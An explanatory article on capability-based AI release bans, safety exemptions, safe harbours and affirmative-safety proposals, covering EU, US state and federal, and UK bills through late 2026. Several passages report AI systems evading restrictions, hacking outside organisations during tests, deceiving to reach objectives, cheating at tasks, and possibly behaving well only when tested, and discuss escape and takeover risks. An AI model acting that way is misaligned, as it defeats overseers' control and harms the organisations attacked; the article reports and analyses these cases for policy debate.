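# Capability-based bans on releasing AI systems and exemptions for strong safety practice

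## Release bans, capability thresholds and safety defences

A capability-based release ban is a law that forbids developers from making an AI system available to others once it can do certain things, or once it passes a threshold on a proxy for capability, such as the amount of computing used to train it. Supporters expect the most capable systems to help criminals break into computer networks or build biological weapons, or to escape their developers' control. Opponents reply that capability alone does not determine how much harm a system will do. A narrower question is how the law should treat developers who can show that their safety practice is sound.

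Suppose a statute forbids the release of any model able to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. A company's tests show that its new model can do this, but the company wants to sell access anyway. It would run the model only on its own servers, block requests for attack code, watch accounts for signs of misuse, reserve the strongest functions for security teams whose identity it has checked, and guard the model file against theft. The company argues that with these safeguards almost nobody could attack anyone with the model, while hospitals and banks could use it to find the holes in their own systems before criminals do. The statute would still forbid the release, because it applies to any model with this capability.

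The case is hypothetical, though events have come close to it. Senator Bernie Sanders announced his plan for a permanent ban on superintelligence on the same September day that OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president thought might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Lawmakers could keep a ban without exemptions, whatever the company argues, lift the ban for a company that proves its system is safe, or impose duties that increase with the risk instead of a ban.

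### Release, frontier models and thresholds

Release means making an AI system available outside its developer. A developer may give access to a few chosen partners, or open the model to the public through a hosted service that keeps the model on the developer's computers. It may also publish the weights, the numbers set during training that define the model. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

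Safeguards such as request filters, monitoring, access limits and security of the weights lower the risk of a capable model without removing its capability. Most of them work only while the developer hosts the model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, takes account of this. It suggests that a provider who keeps control through a platform or web interface could follow up and report misuse, and it assesses a provider's corrective measures in light of how the provider distributes the system, including by open-source release. A ban on release alone does not cover use inside the developer's own company. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, would intervene earlier. His 30 November 2026 outline for legislation includes risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic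 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

The bans and duties under discussion target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines them in this relative way, so the frontier moves whenever someone builds a better model. Because a moving frontier is hard to write into a statute, legislators have often relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover only developers who train models above 10^26 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Providers can still release a model that exceeds the EU threshold, but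 they must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

A capability threshold is a stated level of what a model can do, or of a stand-in such as training compute, at which a rule begins to apply. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) rank the available measures by how closely they track risk. Training compute is easy to count, and developers can forecast it early, but it is a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capabilities, which developers measure by testing the model, are a better but still imperfect proxy. Direct estimates of risk would be ideal, but Koessler and colleagues consider them highly unreliable so far. They recommend using compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for extra safety measures.

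Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote capability thresholds into their own safety policies as triggers for safety measures. A model above a threshold may go ahead once adequate measures are in place. Company policies of this type therefore already contain what an exemption would add to a legal ban.

### Hazard and risk

Safety regulation distinguished hazard from risk long before AI. Hazard is the harm a thing could do. Risk is how likely that harm is, given how people actually use the thing, and how bad it would be. A drum of cyanide is the same hazard in a locked store as in a school corridor, but the risk is much greater in the corridor.

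For a simple model of risk, list the ways in which harm could come about, and for each one multiply its probability p over some period by its severity s. The sum,

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ,

is the expected harm. Safeguards mostly work on the probabilities. A test of capability asks whether the model could bring about some scenario with a large s, and stops there. It is a hazard test. Koessler and her co-authors observed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly did just this, looking at the possibility of large-scale harm and not at its likelihood. They warned that the habit can produce thresholds that are too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences.

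Other industries set limits on risk itself. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that a failure which would prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, operators must commonly make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means adding protections until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

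Rules divide along the same line. A categorical rule forbids everything in a defined class, whatever the risk of the individual case. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes a categorical ban, which depends on whether a system has, or could easily acquire, certain abilities. A risk-based rule sets requirements according to the likelihood and severity of harm in the individual case, taking safeguards into account. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a risk-based test. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it created a foreseeable, near-term danger of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of losses above $1 billion, and only if that danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The company in the opening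 case would have an argument under a test like Anthropic's, and might win, but it would have none under a categorical rule.

This contrast is easily confused with the one between specific rules and general principles, which Schuett and colleagues discuss. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while an order to test for dangerous capabilities by a named protocol is a specific rule. Neither forbids a class of systems. A categorical ban can be as vague as "no superintelligence", and a risk limit can be as exact as one in a billion.

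### Exemption, licence, defence and safe harbour

Lawmakers who want safety practice to count have at least four legal devices available, which public debate tends to confuse with one another. The devices differ in timing and in who bears the burden of proof, meaning who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is not convincing.

| Device | When it operates | Who bears the burden of proof | What that party must prove |
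|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Before release | The developer | That this release meets the conditions for lifting the ban |
| Licence | Before the regulated activity begins | The developer | That it meets the standard for all applicants |
| Safety-practice defence | After release, in answer to a charge | Usually the developer, once the authority has proved the breach | That it took adequate precautions |
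| Safe harbour | The developer qualifies in advance and relies on it if someone later brings a claim | The developer, as to the stated conditions; a challenger may have to rebut a presumption | That it met the conditions, whether or not the release was safe |

An exemption is permission, obtained before release, to do what the ban otherwise forbids. Lawmakers ban a class of releases when they have decided that those releases should not happen, and an exempt developer is the exception. They require a licence, which also comes before release, when they expect releases to happen but want to inspect each developer or model first. One bill can do both. Sanders and Casar's bill would forbid superintelligence outright and, for advanced models short of it, require a federal charter and approval before public release, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

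A safety-practice defence lets a developer charged after releasing a model argue that it took adequate precautions. The developer judges its own precautions, releases the model without prior permission, and finds out later whether a court agrees. The difference from an exemption matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. A developer that needs an exemption cannot release the model while doubt remains, but with only a defence, the model has already been released and the doubt bears on who pays or is punished. If the weights are open, even a conviction would not undo the release.

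Some defences depend on the purpose of the activity, not on the precautions taken. For instance, the EU's new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material does not apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which covers police work and testing systems for compliance.

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a developer who meets stated conditions will not be held liable, or will be presumed to have acted properly. The AI Act contains provisions of this type for high-risk systems, which include those used for safety functions in regulated products. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system that satisfies certain conditions in a separate EU cybersecurity regulation "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's own cybersecurity requirements. This gives the provider certainty, but how well it protects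 the public depends on the conditions.

Whichever approach lawmakers choose, the developer needs a way to present its evidence. Engineers in other safety-critical fields use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. An independent verifier, an outside body licensed or registered by government, may then examine the developer's models or practices. Anthropic's draft would give this work to evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the listed kinds.

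### What a developer might prove

The company with the cyber-capable model could set out to prove any of three propositions, and they are further apart than they sound.

The company could argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability, because the test was faulty or because later training removed the skill. If so, the model falls outside the ban and the company needs no exemption. But a model that refuses to write attack code still has the ability to write it. Refusal is a safeguard that users may find a way around.

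The company could argue that the remaining risk is low. That depends on how well the filters hold up, and also on factors the company does not control. Koessler and colleagues list the number of malicious actors, their capacity and willingness to use the model, and how well society has prepared. Good safety practice is therefore only part of the evidence that the risk is low.

Or the company could argue that it took reasonable care, because it tested the model thoroughly, paid outsiders to attack it, fixed the flaws they found and followed the best standards of the day. Only this argument is purely about practice, and it can be true of a release that does great harm. A month after release, for example, a stranger might find a way past the filters that no tester had thought of, and a criminal group might use it to shut down a hospital network. The company's care would still have been reasonable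 given what anyone knew at the time, but it would not have prevented the harm. A careless developer, on the other hand, may release a model that never hurts anybody. It is natural for a court assigning blame to ask about care, but the remaining risk seems the better question for an official deciding whether to allow the release at all. The British nuclear limits give some weight to care, but no amount of it makes a risk above the upper limit acceptable.

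Legislators sometimes combine a test of the provider's care with a test of the system's risk. The EU's new prohibitions cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider may not market a system whose intended purpose is to make such material, whatever its safeguards. Other systems are banned only if their design or capabilities make the material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and they lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent that result reliably. The recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation, add that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the underlying technical capability. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and also demonstrably prevent the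 output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The first requirement is a test of care and the second a test of risk, so a provider that matched its best competitors' safeguards would still fail if those safeguards had little effect.

This arrangement does not exactly fit any of the four devices. It is not an exemption, because nobody applies for permission. It looks more like a safety-practice defence, but the law makes the absence of safeguards part of the definition of what it forbids. An authority would therefore seem to have to show that the safeguards were inadequate, whereas under an ordinary defence the provider would have to show that they were adequate.

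### The law in December 2026

No statute in force in the European Union or the United States appears to ban the release of an AI system on capability alone. The nearest is the EU prohibition just described, which covers a capable general system only if it lacks adequate safeguards. It applies from 2 December 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that same day that the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Federal safeguards are largely voluntary, and the firmer duties come from the states, according to *United States* (Tam): California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and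 Connecticut has narrower rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The government can still act against particular models by order, as it did in June 2026 against two of Anthropic's Claude models, but such an order is not a standing ban. In Congress, the superintelligence ban was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead authors was rewriting that act, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senate negotiators have a further draft that would combine a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models, according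 to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

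## The case for a ban with no safety defence

Supporters of a ban with no safety defence hold that, for the most capable AI systems, no safety evidence from a developer should justify an exemption. They argue that nobody yet knows how to produce good enough evidence, and that nobody could repair the damage if the evidence turned out to be wrong. The fullest attempt to write this position into law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders (independent, Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat, Texas) announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September.

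### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. Below that level, it would pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems that took 10^25 or more operations to train (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). That is almost exactly the EU's threshold. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

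People who break or try to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

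The sponsors' summary and two press releases mention no exception to the permanent ban, and their description of how dangerous capabilities would be handled leaves little room for one. Sanders and Casar say the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Neither remedy takes safeguards into account. Despite its filters and identity checks, the company in the opening case would presumably have to remove the attack capability from its model, which is much harder than controlling who uses the model.

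Casar has also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for, and the difference would matter a great deal to developers. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has already reported an AI tool using deception to reach its objective. A strict ban on deceptive systems might therefore apply to models far below superintelligence.

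The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. Their summary of 3 September defined it as a system that shows, or can easily be modified to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, defined it as an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Under the new wording, a system must outperform humans rather than equal them, and in most domains rather than a broad range. The old wording would probably have covered artificial general intelligence in the usual sense of AI that equals human reasoning, and so perhaps OpenAI's Astra, released the same day as the summary. The sponsors' wording already varied on 3 September, when their press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban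 Artificial Superintelligence*, described systems that "surpass" human intelligence.

A separate part of the definition changed little. It covers any system capable enough to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government, regardless of how the system compares with people on ordinary tasks.

### A ban that ends for everyone at once

Some supporters of a prohibition would accept lifting it, but only on conditions that no single company could meet by itself. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public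 support for doing so.

A developer cannot meet either condition, scientific consensus or public support, just by submitting evidence about its own model. Scientific consensus requires other researchers to see the method and agree that it works, so a company with a secret technique would have to publish it. Public support does not depend on the merits of one system. The ban also ends for every developer at once, so no company gains a head start by being the first to satisfy an official. With an exemption, one developer presents evidence about one system, perhaps in confidence, and if it succeeds, its competitors are still under the ban.

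Sanders had already proposed a collective ban of this kind in March, on building data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. A builder could not get an exemption by showing that its own data centre was harmless. The pause in the September bill would work the same way until the new department was ready, and individual approvals would follow. The permanent ban goes further than the Statement in that it has no stated end, so lifting it would presumably take another Act of Congress.

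The Statement does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, or how many dissenting scientists would be enough to prevent one. Lifting the ban for every company at once may also weaken the incentive to do safety research, because a company that paid heavily to solve the problem would lift the ban for its rivals too. Supporters could answer that governments and universities can fund this research, and that a company that might win an exemption by keeping a safety method secret has little reason to publish it.

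### The British bill and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, drafted a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems, create criminal offences to back the ban, and require the government to seek a worldwide prohibition. It defines a system as superintelligent if the system can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, displace or get round the human authorities.

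The British bill would also monitor and restrict "precursors". According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), these are resources or inputs that developers could use to build superintelligence. Controls on inputs can begin before anyone has trained a dangerous model. In the American debate, "precursors" instead means traits of a model, such as the ability to deceive.

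*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support of the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes this one as unlikely to get much beyond its second reading, which Parliament had set for 13 November.

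The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California that has worked on the control of advanced AI since the early 2000s, holds the most pessimistic version of the position. Its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They want an international halt. In November 2025 MIRI's researchers published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, stop research that leads towards superintelligence, and verify compliance by tracking AI chips. On this view, the quality of one company's safety practice is irrelevant because even the best current practice would fail.

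### Whether anyone could prove control

An exemption would require a developer to prove that its system will stay under human control. Testers check ordinary software by running it under many conditions and examining the results. This works if they can tell a good result from a bad one and the program behaves in the test as it will in use. A system more capable than its overseers might make plans too complicated for them to judge, or recognise a test and behave well only until it was over. A dangerous system could then pass the same tests as a safe one. Sobel told Parliament that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control".

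Sanders and Casar point to events at OpenAI in July 2026. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 of the company's AI agents got onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round their restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors argue that if developers cannot reliably control or even monitor today's systems, they should not build stronger ones.

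These incidents support the argument only in part. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, but Mondaq traces the models' internet access to a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner. MeriTalk likewise reports that a testing misconfiguration gave Meta's model internet access before it hacked another company. More careful developers could have prevented such mistakes, which is, if anything, a reason to reward careful developers. Research by the AI Security Institute is more troubling for anyone who would rely on tests, because it suggests that as models become more capable, their cheating at tasks could become harder to detect. Even so, none of these systems was superintelligent, and predicting from them a system that nobody could control is an extrapolation. Some critics, Axios reports, go further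 and regard talk of doom as another form of hype for the AI industry.

A more awkward objection applies even if the whole argument is correct. If no developer can prove control, no developer will obtain an exemption, so including one in the law does no harm. It would go unused until somebody found a method that worked. To answer this objection, supporters of an absolute ban must also argue that officials would grant exemptions the evidence did not justify.

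### Harm that cannot be undone

A regulator that forbids a safe system can later change its mind, and people lose the benefits only until then, but nobody could reverse a decision to permit a system that escapes control and disempowers humanity. This difference makes waiting valuable, because more evidence may arrive in the meantime. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Mondaq. That is one person's estimate and is not based on a record of similar events, but many people would still find the argument convincing if the figure were much smaller.

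Even if each approval meets a high standard, the total risk can become large as the number of approvals grows. Suppose an official approves only systems that are 99 per cent certain to be safe, and that this confidence is justified. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty approved systems is unsafe is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent.

Delay also does permanent harm, because a patient who dies before a treatment arrives does not benefit when the ban ends. Both Casar and Sobel expect AI to bring advances in medicine. They reply that their bills leave ordinary AI alone, and Roll Call reports Casar's assurance that his bill would not pause all AI systems. But his pause would stop work on every system above 10^25 operations, including any that might have been useful in medicine, for as long as the new department took to set up.

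The argument from irreversibility is strongest for a system that could overpower its developers, and strong for open weights, which nobody can recall. It is much weaker for a cyber-capable model that a developer hosts on its own servers, because the developer can withdraw access when something goes wrong. Criminals may have done serious damage by then, but society can recover from the shutdown of a hospital network, whereas it could not recover from losing control of AI altogether. A ban on such hosted models therefore needs another justification for refusing exemptions.

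### A line that inspectors and rival states can check

If a ban has no exceptions, an inspector only has to establish whether a system falls inside the forbidden class. A safety exemption would also require the inspector to judge the developer's filters, security, staff and test results, which the developer will usually know far more about than the government does. Companies also have more to gain from a dispute when the standard is a matter of judgement.

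Supporters think the same simplicity would help rival states reach an agreement. Neither the United States nor China would readily trust the other's claim that a laboratory was safe enough for an exception. Each could more easily check that nobody was assembling the chips for a very large training run, which is why MIRI's draft limits computing power. Both national bills would direct their governments to seek a worldwide ban. Sanders compares this task to the arms control talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

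However, superintelligence is not obviously a clear threshold. The sponsors of the American bill announced two different definitions within three weeks, and inspectors would still have to decide which domains count and whose performance to use as the human standard. The British definition depends on the damage a system *can* cause, which is hard to establish until the system has caused it. A limit on training compute avoids these disputes, but it catches harmless systems and misses dangerous ones that took little compute to train. Supporters accept that a workable rule will catch some harmless systems. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, called for "a more measured approach".

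Other countries might not stop. The Los Angeles Times says a central argument against sweeping restrictions is that development could slow in the United States while China carries on. President Trump told the UN that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". The British government made a related point when it rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems, saying that blocking access in the United Kingdom would not stop people developing or misusing a system elsewhere.

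Supporters of a ban reply that nobody wins such a race, because an uncontrollable system is as dangerous to the country that builds it as to its rivals. They also cite the companies' own leaders. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down on a similar condition. Such statements suggest that some developers are racing because they expect the others to, a problem that a common rule can solve, but they do not show that China would agree to one. Among the supporters, Sanders and Casar would begin the American pause at once, whatever other countries do, while MIRI's plan depends on an agreement that includes China. If China refused, the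 American ban would still prevent an American catastrophe, but it might leave the most capable systems in the hands of a government that had accepted no limits.

### How an exemption could restart the race

Supporters of an absolute ban expect exemptions to become routine. Once one developer obtains an exemption, its competitors lose customers and investors every month they lack one, so they apply too. They cite the first approval as a precedent and complain of unfair treatment if the official asks more of them than of the first applicant. The official then has to justify each refusal, even though the law puts the burden of proof on the applicant. Meanwhile, developers who expect eventual approval will keep building so they are ready for it. The ban could therefore end up only delaying releases.

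Companies' past promises give supporters some evidence. Meta and OpenAI each said in 2025 that they would halt development if a system went beyond what they could operate safely and they lacked safeguards. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, none of them has taken meaningful steps to back up these commitments. That is the sponsors' judgement of companies they want to restrain. The promises were also voluntary, so each developer decides for itself whether it has met the condition. A legal exemption would give that decision to someone else, and an official with no shares in the company should find it easier to refuse.

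Sanders does not trust the political system to protect that official. AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, and he blames a "corrupt campaign finance system". The companies could use the same money to persuade Congress to repeal the ban, but repeal needs a public vote on a rule for the whole industry, whereas an agency can weaken a standard one application at a time. The strength of this argument depends on how well the agency could resist pressure, and other industries provide better evidence on that than AI does so far.

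The argument is also a problem for Sanders and Casar's own bill. Their department would issue charters and approve releases of advanced AI, so it would face every pressure just described. If officials cannot withstand the companies, it is hard to see why they should decide about systems just below superintelligence, especially when they would also decide which systems are below it. The sponsors could answer that mistakes about lesser systems are easier to survive, but that answer works only if somebody can reliably tell in advance which systems are lesser.

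### Why supporters would ban development too

A law that forbids only release would let a developer train a superintelligent system and use it on its own premises. All the proposals described here also forbid development, with good reason given the dangers they are meant to prevent. The July agents escaped from OpenAI during a test, before any customer was involved. In Sobel's words, a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and it would be there whether or not its developer had offered it for sale.

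Casar is especially concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. A company can do this entirely in-house, and the public learns of the result only if the company releases it. A ban on release might encourage the practice, since a developer that cannot sell its best model still has reason to use it for research. Outsiders would then have fewer chances to examine the model, and it could still be stolen.

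Under a capability-based ban on development, a developer may learn that it has broken the law only after breaking it, because it cannot measure what a system can do until it has trained at least part of it. The bills try to deal with this by acting earlier. The American bill would pause training above a fixed amount of compute and later require plans in advance, while the British bill would control the inputs. These measures require the government to monitor what happens inside companies and data centres, which is more intrusive than checking what they sell, and they restrict research that might have turned out to be harmless or useful for safety. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, accepts such powers. He argued that the proposed kill switch would help if the government believed that someone was developing superintelligence in the UK, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’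 to shut down rogue AI systems*.

An exemption from a release ban would usually rest on request filters and identity checks, but these do not restrain a model that the company's own researchers are running with the filters turned off.

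## The case for a ban that proof of safety can lift

Filters and identity checks can do a good deal to protect the public when a developer hosts its model and sells access to it. Some supporters of a ban would therefore let developers rely on these safeguards. They would forbid release above the threshold by default, and permit it once the developer has proved that the risk is low enough. They share many of the fears behind an absolute ban, but expect that a careful developer will be able to prove this for some models and some kinds of release.

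### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle, taken from industries such as nuclear power, to AI. Under the proposal, a regulator lists the catastrophes it wants to prevent and sets a maximum acceptable probability for each. The developer must then show that its activities keep each risk below its limit. A lack of evidence that the model is dangerous is not enough.

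As examples, they suggest limiting the risk of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons to 1 in 100,000, the risk of AI systems escaping human control to 1 in 100,000, and the risk of an unprecedented concentration of power to 1 in 1,000. They do not say what period these limits cover, and a real law would need to. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per year allows about ten times as much risk over a decade as a limit of 1 in 100,000 per decade.

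When the evidence doesn't show whether a model's risk is above or below the limit, the burden of proof decides whether the model can be released. Suppose tests and expert judgement put the risk between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, and the limit is 1 in 100,000. The government couldn't prove the model too dangerous, and the developer couldn't prove it safe enough, so the model could be released if the burden were on the government but not if it were on the developer. In general, if the plausible range runs from L to H and the limit is T, a rule that puts the burden on the government stops a release only when L > T, while affirmative safety allows one only when H < T, so the rules disagree whenever T falls between L and H.

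This would probably happen often with frontier models. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may yield only "a very broad plausible range". They also recommend affirmative safety and setting the limits with a margin for error.

Wasil and colleagues go further and treat poor understanding of a system as a risk in itself. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had survived earlier flights with eroded seals, but nobody fully understood the erosion, so those flights did not guarantee that the next one would be safe. By the same reasoning, a model's good behavior in every test is not enough proof of safety if the developer cannot explain it. The developer could also submit evidence about its security, safety culture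 and emergency plans.

### California's exemption

The best-known attempt to write an exemption for frontier models into law was SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers had to protect them from theft, be able to shut them down, and write and follow a safety protocol. A developer could avoid most of these duties by making a "positive safety determination", which the bill later called a "limited duty exemption".

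The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) explains that the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. A capability was hazardous if people could use the model to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered damage on that scale from the model's own criminal conduct, and other threats of similar severity. A capability counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without such a model, but it counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out.

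By June, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had a looser standard of "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. A developer could also claim the exemption for a model no more capable than one that was already exempt, or than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury, but no official had to agree. A developer that made an error in good faith still complied with the exemption rules if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the ordinary duties.

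This exemption was for weak models, regardless of how careful their developers were. The company in the opening case could not have qualified, because its model has the capability and the company only controls who can use it. Safeguards mattered under a different clause, which barred developers from releasing non-exempt models while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. That clause was closer than the exemption to a ban that proof of safety can lift.

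Industry groups called the exemption a catch-22, arguing that a developer had to test a model to know what it could do, but could not train the model until it had certified what it could do. The Senate committee replied that they had misread the bill, which only required a developer to determine *whether* it could rule out hazardous capabilities. A developer that could not rule them out could still train the model with the protections in place, test it, and try again. The committee seems to have had the stronger argument. But it also expected most developers to be unable to make the determination before training, so at that stage the exemption would mainly have helped companies whose models were well behind the frontier.

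The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected to the exemption in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 18 June. It found the idea of assessing a model before it existed confusing. Its more basic objection was that the bill assumed models above the threshold were inherently risky, so it made little sense to excuse some of them from every duty. The committee's amendments abolished the exemption, required every covered developer to assess risk, and from 2028 required a certificate from an accredited auditor before release. They also prohibited developers from making a dangerous release, because the committee thought the old wording, which told developers to "refrain" from one, might only require them to try to avoid it.

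According to Safe Secure AI's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, further amendments in August replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill, which moved the test from the system's risk to the developer's conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### New York's deployment clause

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a simpler rule, with no exemption to apply for. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model that committed a serious crime with "no meaningful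 human intervention". "Deploy" covered releasing the model and most of the developer's own uses of it, but not training or testing.

Safeguards mattered under this clause because they affect whether a risk is unreasonable, and a separate clause required developers to install appropriate ones before deployment. But developers did not have to prove anything in advance. The attorney general could seek an injunction or a penalty of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for later violations, but would presumably have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, so in a doubtful case the model would have gone on sale. Although the clause was worded as a ban, it left the burden of proof with the state rather than placing it on the developer, as affirmative safety would.

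Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. The text she signed still required developers to put safeguards in place and barred them from deploying models without those safeguards, as the lawyer Michael Atleson points out in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The agreed changes, which Hochul signed into law on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*), removed the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk, according to the Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

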